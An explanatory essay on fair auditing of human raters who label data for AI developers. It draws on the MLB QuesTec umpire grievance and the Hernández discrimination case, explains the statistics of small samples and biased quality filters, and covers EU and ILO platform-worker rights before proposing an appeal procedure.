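**Developers should test for a bias in both directions after reporting it to raters.** If a developer tells raters that they have been marking down answers in Indian English, some may start to mark them up. The developer can check for this by planting the same mistake in matched pairs of answers, one in Indian English and one in another variety. Raters who overcorrect would miss the mistake more often in the Indian English version. The developer should repeat the test some months later, because umpires' adjustments had faded by their next game, while the apparent overcorrection in the WNBA lasted a few seasons. Giving the report to randomly chosen raters first would also help show whether people change when they learn about a bias in private,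 which Pope and colleagues left open.

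## What should be done when raters say the audit is unfair?

A rater who gets a low score, or is told that they mark down answers in Indian English, may say the audit is unfair. They may be right, since the audit's answer key can be wrong and some raters get harder work than others. The developer needs to check each complaint, because dismissing them all could miss these faults and accepting them all would make it impossible to correct raters. The first step is to establish what the rater is claiming, because different claims need different evidence.

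### Six complaints and their tests

| The rater's claim | How to test it | What to do if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument is wrong | Ask someone who hasn't seen the answer on file to solve the item afresh | Correct or drop the item and rescore everyone |
| My cases were harder | Compare the rater with colleagues who judged similar items | Adjust the score for difficulty |
| The standard is contested | Check whether the guidelines rule out the rater's answer | Stop counting the answer as an error and clarify the guidelines |
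| The scores disadvantage my group | Compare groups on matched items, and look for items that one group fails unusually often | Repair those items and review past penalties |
| The penalty is out of proportion | Calculate how often a competent rater would incur it by bad luck | Require more evidence or reduce the penalty |
| I treat everyone alike | Give this rater matched pairs that differ only in the feature in question | Withdraw the accusation |

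An auditor can test whether a rater had harder cases by calculating how many errors an average colleague would make on the same mix of work. Suppose raters err on 15% of hard items and 4% of easy ones. An average colleague would then err on 12.8% of a workload that was 80% hard items (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 4%). A rater with that workload and a 12% error rate is therefore slightly better than average, even if the whole workforce errs on 8.4% of its items because 40% of them are hard. The auditor should decide which items are hard without using this rater's answers, because otherwise the rater's own mistakes would make the items look harder.

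An accurate score can still lead to an unfair penalty. Suppose a developer closes the account of anyone who gets six or more of 50 known-answer items wrong. A good rater, with a true error rate of 5%, has about a 4% chance of failing one such test. If the developer repeats the test every month, that rater has a 37% chance of losing the account within a year. Closing an account only if the rater also fails a retest on new items would cut that yearly risk to under 2%.

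Raters who say they treat everyone alike may be sincere and still have a bias they are unaware of. The NBA also denied the bias that researchers found in its referees' calls. The auditor should mix the matched pairs into ordinary work unannounced, since Parsons and colleagues found that umpires favoured their own race only when scrutiny was low. The auditor also needs evidence about the rater who is complaining, who may not favour longer answers even if raters on average do.

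### The umpires' grievance against QuesTec

Baseball umpires made several of these complaints at once. MLB installed the QuesTec cameras in 2001 without the umpires' agreement, according to Sports Business Daily (2017). The cameras located the sides of the strike zone automatically, but an employee who often earned $50 or $100 a game set the top and bottom by drawing lines on a photograph of each pitch.

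Lawrence Journal-World's *Umps, players agree* (2003) reported that 47 of the 68 umpires declared in March 2003 that they had no confidence in the QuesTec system. They said that the scores depended too much on the operator and varied from park to park, and that they were calling pitches the way they expected QuesTec to register them instead of giving their honest judgment. They argued in their grievance that QuesTec was not a "reasonable means to assess" their performance, according to Sports Illustrated's *Man vs. Machine* (2003). MLB denied that the system varied significantly between parks and said that it wouldn't penalise umpires for tiny deviations. Its head of umpiring said, "we can't conceive of another way to set a standard."

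The physicist Robert Adair (2003), in *Cameras and Computers, or Umpires?*, examined the scores from about 600 games in 2002.

| Umpire's call and QuesTec's call | Pitches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 71,164 | 84.8% |
| Disagreed, but would agree if the pitch moved by two inches | 4,970 | 5.9% |
| Disagreed by more than two inches | 7,757 | 9.2% |

MLB treated the middle row as acceptable, so the dispute was about the 7,757 disagreements in the last row. Adair estimated that about half of them arose because QuesTec and the umpires used different strike zones. On low pitches, umpires called a ball where QuesTec called a strike 2,007 times and did the reverse only 18 times, whereas careless umpires would have erred in both directions.

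QuesTec's own mistakes may explain much of the rest. The company had tested its system on 44 pitches and found that random errors were typically less than half an inch, far too small to cause a disagreement of two inches. But it had calibrated the cameras more carefully for that test than it did for games, and 44 pitches are too few to reveal rare failures. Operators discarded about five pitches a game because the computed path was obviously wrong. Adair suspected that less obvious failures stayed in the scores and might account for almost all the remaining disagreements, though he had no way to count them.

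The umpires also claimed that QuesTec was wrong in at least half of its disagreements with them. The strong disagreements covered only 9.2% of pitches, so QuesTec could have been at fault in half of them by misplacing fewer than one pitch in 20. A writer at Baseball Prospectus called the umpires' claim impossible, arguing that QuesTec would need an obvious malfunction to contradict a correct umpire half the time, but this confuses a share of disagreements with a share of all pitches. The writer had a better case against the umpires' other claim, that QuesTec was accurate only to within six inches. The writer also faulted MLB for not testing the system on disputed calls with more cameras before using it.

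Adair found that the differences between umpires' scores were almost entirely due to chance. The 79 umpires averaged about 1,060 scored pitches each. If all had the same true agreement rate of 90.8% (counting acceptable disagreements as agreement), chance alone would have put about one in five below the 90% that MLB expected. Umpires also believed that MLB had promised to use the 2002 scores only for training, and that it had then considered them when choosing umpires for the post-season. Scores too noisy to rank individuals can still help with training, for instance by showing that umpires as a group call low pitches differently from the machine.

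An arbitrator, Jerome Ross, held hearings on the grievance. QuesTec's project manager, Ivan Santucci, told Baseball Prospectus that supervisors made the final judgment on an umpire's performance and that operators could drop or reprocess a pitch if anyone questioned its strike zone. The two sides settled in December 2004 as part of a new labour contract. Blum (2004) wrote for the Associated Press that human supervisors would use videotape and inspection during games to evaluate any umpire whom QuesTec rated below standard. The union's lawyer said that a supervisor, Frank Pulli, had adjusted the QuesTec scores the previous season, and that every umpire met the standard afterwards.

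That outcome might mean that the low scores were bad luck or machine mistakes, as Adair's analysis would suggest, or that Pulli was lenient. The result alone doesn't show which. The settlement sent only low scores to a supervisor, so the review could correct a score that was too low but not one that was too high. A supervisor who reviews only below-standard umpires also knows QuesTec's result in advance. Video can show that the system misplaced a pitch, but not which strike zone umpires should have been calling.

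### Hernández's case against the league

The umpire Ángel Hernández complained of discrimination, which is harder to test for than a camera fault. Hernández, who was born in Cuba, had worked in MLB since at least 1993. Starting in 2011, he applied several times to become a crew chief, the leader of a four-person umpiring crew, and MLB chose white umpires each time. He sued in 2017 over those decisions and MLB's failure to assign him to the World Series.

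His most specific evidence came from two sets of ratings. Observers filed reports on umpires during the season, and MLB issued a broader evaluation at the end. The table shows the number of "Exceeds Standard" ratings from 2011 to 2016.

| | In reports during the season | In year-end evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández | 9 | 4 |
| One white umpire who became crew chief | 5 | 5 |
| Another white umpire who became crew chief | 5 | 10 |

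Hernández argued that MLB had artificially lowered his year-end ratings. In 2015 the last umpire in the table received four "Exceeds Standard" ratings at year-end after receiving none in the in-season reports.

MLB replied that Joe Torre, the executive who made the decisions, hadn't read the field reports for any umpire. Torre said he cared most about leadership, and that Hernández had dwelt on a disputed call in a 2013 game instead of accepting responsibility for it. Under the labour contract, year-end evaluations also drew on executives' observations and electronic strike-zone data, so they didn't have to match the field reports. Hernández alleged that Torre had disliked him since 2001, when Torre managed the New York Yankees and publicly criticised one of his calls. A personal grudge would also be unfair, but it wouldn't prove racial discrimination.

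In *Hernandez v. The Office of the Commissioner of Baseball*, district judge J. Paul Oetken ruled for MLB in March 2021 without a trial, because he thought no reasonable juror could find that its explanation was a cover for discrimination. He accepted that the relationship between the field reports and the year-end ratings was unclear. Torre had testified that the year-end ratings came from the field reports, and that he considered the year-end ratings when choosing umpires for the World Series. Lower year-end ratings could therefore have hurt Hernández even if Torre never saw the field reports. But Oetken described the comparisons as a "handful of cherry-picked examples" that couldn't establish a systematic effort to lower anyone's ratings.

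In response to that criticism, an analyst could have run a better test by checking whether minority umpires' year-end ratings were lower than their field reports would predict. Field reports may also be biased, so this would test only for bias introduced between the field reports and the year-end ratings. MLB had 68 full-time umpires in each of the first three seasons and 76 in each of the next three, or 432 umpire-seasons. An MLB document from 2013 put the minority share of umpires at 7%, so the comparison would include about 30 minority umpire-seasons from roughly five people.

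The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the ruling in *Hernandez v. Commissioner of Baseball* (2023). The court noted that MLB had filled twelve crew-chief openings between 2011 and 2017, all with white umpires. Hernández called this an "inexorable zero", a phrase from a 1977 Supreme Court case about the near-total absence of minority drivers from a trucking company's long-distance routes. The court said he had to show that a particular practice caused the disparity, and that giving one executive sole discretion over promotions wasn't unlawful in itself. It contrasted his case with one in Albany, where a fire chief favoured applicants who knew him and had relatives in the department. That practice would tend to keep minority applicants out because few of the department's firefighters belonged to a minority.

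### How much can ten promotions show?

MLB's expert calculated that, without discrimination, there was a 59% to 79% chance that no minority umpire would be promoted from 2011 to 2017. That range corresponds to a candidate pool that was about 2% to 4% minority for each of the twelve openings.

We can learn little from such a zero, as a simpler case shows. Suppose 10% of the candidates for every promotion belong to a minority, and each promotion is independent of the others. If all candidates have the same chance, the probability that none of ten promotions goes to a minority candidate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table also includes two kinds of unequal treatment.

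| Chance given to each minority candidate | No minority candidate in 10 promotions | No minority candidate in 40 promotions |
|---|---|---|
| The same as other candidates | 35% | 1.5% |
| Half that of other candidates | 58% | 12% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Zero minority promotions in ten is the lowest possible result, yet it occurs more than a third of the time under equal treatment. A test at the usual 5% level therefore couldn't detect discrimination against minority candidates, even if the employer rejected all of them on purpose, so a non-significant result isn't evidence of fairness. Ten promotions without a minority candidate are slightly more likely under unequal treatment, so they raise the suspicion only a little.

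Small numbers also weaken some of the evidence in MLB's favour. Oetken noted that MLB had assigned a Latino umpire to the World Series in 2011 and 2015, which seemed to him unlikely if it were discriminating. The six World Series from 2011 to 2016 had 42 umpiring places. Since 7% of umpires were from minorities, equal treatment would have given them about three of those places on average. The actual count of two is close to what either equal treatment or moderate discrimination would produce.

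Oetken observed that the absence of minority promotions might have been stronger evidence if MLB had employed more minority umpires. When they make up 7% of the pool, the chance of promoting none of them falls below 5% only after 42 promotions. MLB had 13 openings from 2011 to 2019, so at that pace 42 promotions would take about 29 years. Discrimination is therefore harder to show with promotion statistics when an employer has few minority workers, whatever the reason it has so few. Oetken recognised that claimants may show discrimination by other means, and a court has to decide whether they have met the burden of proof. An auditor can instead report which sizes of bias the data rule out, without having to choose between "biased" and "fair".

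Raters make far more decisions than MLB makes promotions, so a developer can often reach a firmer conclusion than the court could. Before claiming that two groups of raters have similar error rates, the developer should decide how large a gap would matter, perhaps three percentage points. The data support the claim if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies between −3 and +3 points. If both groups truly err on 8% of items, the developer needs about 1,700 independent checked items from each group for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. With only 200 items from each, the interval would extend about five points in either direction even if the observed error rates were identical.

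### When a quality filter removes one group

Developers often use known-answer items to decide whose work to keep. A cut-off can turn a few faulty items into a large difference between groups. Suppose a developer excludes anyone who gets four or more of 20 items wrong, and that British and Indian raters are equally careful, with both groups erring on 8% of sound items. But in four of the 20 items, the answer key treats a correct Indian English expression as a mistake, and Indian raters accept that expression half the time.

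| | British raters | Indian raters |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for errors, all 20 items | 8% | 16% |
| Excluded, with all 20 items | 7% | 42% |
| Excluded, after removing the four faulty items | 3% | 3% |

The faulty items double the Indian raters' apparent error rate but multiply their exclusions by six, because many of these raters were already close to the cut-off. If the project began with 100 raters from each country, Indian raters would fall from 50% of the workforce to 38%. The remaining raters would agree with the answer key more often, so the filter would seem to have improved quality. A reward model trained on their choices would learn less about which Indian English expressions are acceptable.

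A filter can also remove a point of view, as Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency test may have done. If the filter excludes people whose view the guidelines allow, the developer has changed the standard without deciding to.

The developer can find out why a filter excludes more of one group by comparing the groups' results on each item. In the example, Indian and British raters fail 16 of the items equally often, but Indian raters fail the other four much more often. A specialist in Indian English should then check the expected answers to those four. An item that one group fails more often isn't necessarily faulty, because the group may lack knowledge that the work requires. The developer should therefore check an item's answer before deleting it, and shouldn't delete items merely to equalize the exclusion rates.

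### What rights do raters have?

A closed account costs a rater income immediately, even if the decision is later reversed. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The survey wasn't about AI raters, so it can't show how often companies wrongly close raters' accounts. Successful appeals also don't measure the accuracy of all closures, because some people with good grounds never appeal. But the result is a good reason not to treat an automated closure as proof of misconduct.

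The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), addresses such decisions. It covers paid work that a platform organises online, as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and its rules on automated management also protect self-employed people. It therefore seems to apply to a platform that uses software to monitor or manage raters working in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere or hires them through a subcontractor. It doesn't cover raters who work outside the EU.

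The directive requires member states to give such workers several rights.

- Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their automated decision systems and the grounds on which they refuse payment or suspend accounts.
- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- Workers can obtain an explanation of an automated decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority to deal with it.
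- Platforms must give written reasons when an automated system takes or supports a decision to refuse payment or close an account.
- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how such decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment.

Workers can also get human review of significant decisions and contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

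Most EU countries have yet to put these rights into national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli had named the first three the day before the deadline. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. A directive usually binds private companies only through national law, so a rater in Germany can't yet rely on most of these rights against a platform.

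Raters in those countries still have some protection, because the EU's general data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

A global treaty could extend similar rights beyond Europe, though it binds only countries that ratify it. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The definition of a platform in the treaty's text, the ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026), includes those that organise online work. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, workers must be able to request a written explanation of a serious automated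 decision, and a review with appropriate human involvement if the platform withholds payment or deactivates their account.

A right to human review gives raters little protection if the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends. A developer can test reviewers in the same way as other overseers, by adding invented cases to their queue in which the software wrongly recommends closing a good rater's account, and checking whether they approve most of those closures.

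### An appeal procedure

The procedure below is a proposal based on these disputes. It goes further than the QuesTec settlement, which provided for a second review only after a low score and left the underlying measurements in use.

1. **Disclose the item and the standard.** Show the rater the item, their answer, the answer on file and the guideline that makes one right and the other wrong. Retire the item afterwards, since the rater may share it. The developer needs a steady supply of new items to do this, but raters can't contest a mistake that they aren't allowed to see.

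2. **Hold the penalty until the appeal is over.** Keep the account open unless there is an urgent reason to close it, such as evidence of fraud. If the developer doubts the rater's work in the meantime, it can pay for the work and leave it out of the training data.

3. **Have a blind second reviewer decide.** Give the reviewer the item and the guidelines, but not the rater's answer, the answer on file or the rater's identity. Mix disputed items with undisputed ones so that the reviewer can't tell which are under appeal. If the reviewer reaches the rater's answer, uphold the appeal. If the reviewer thinks that the guidelines allow both answers, the standard is contested and the rater didn't make an error.

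4. **Correct faulty items for everyone.** Suppose 300 raters saw a faulty item, 90 failed it and six appealed. Correcting only those six scores would leave 84 people with an error they didn't make. The developer should rescore all 300 and reopen any penalties that depended on the item. Raters who gave the old answer in good faith shouldn't receive a new penalty.

5. **Check some failures that nobody appealed.** Raters who need the income most, or who write less confidently in the language of the appeal form, may be less likely to complain. A random sample of failed items would catch faults that affect them. The developer should also recheck some items that raters passed, because an answer key can credit wrong answers too.

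6. **Reconsider the penalty separately.** A rater can lose the argument about an item and still have a good case against losing the account. The person deciding should know how many items the score rests on and how often a competent rater would get such a score by chance. They should also be able to choose training or another test instead of closing the account.

7. **Publish error rates by group, with their uncertainty.** Include the number of raters in each group as well as the number of items, and report how many people from each group the developer excluded. Combine or withhold figures for groups so small that readers could identify individuals.

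The last step requires information that raters may not want to give. The Platform Work Directive prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin, political opinions or health from personal data. A developer therefore shouldn't guess a rater's ethnicity from their name or writing. Raters could instead volunteer the information to an independent analyst who reports only group totals. Other data protection rules would still apply, and raters who volunteer may differ from the rest.

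A published result might look like this invented one.

| Group | Raters | Checked items | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British raters | 60 | 3,000 | 8% |
| Indian raters | 12 | 600 | 10% |

Treating every item as independent would give a 95% interval of about −0.6 to +4.6 points for the two-point gap. But if raters' true error rates vary by about three points within each group, the interval widens to about −1.2 to +5.2, mainly because there are only twelve Indian raters. The developer could truthfully announce "no significant difference", but should also publish the interval so that raters can see that the data are compatible with a gap of five points.
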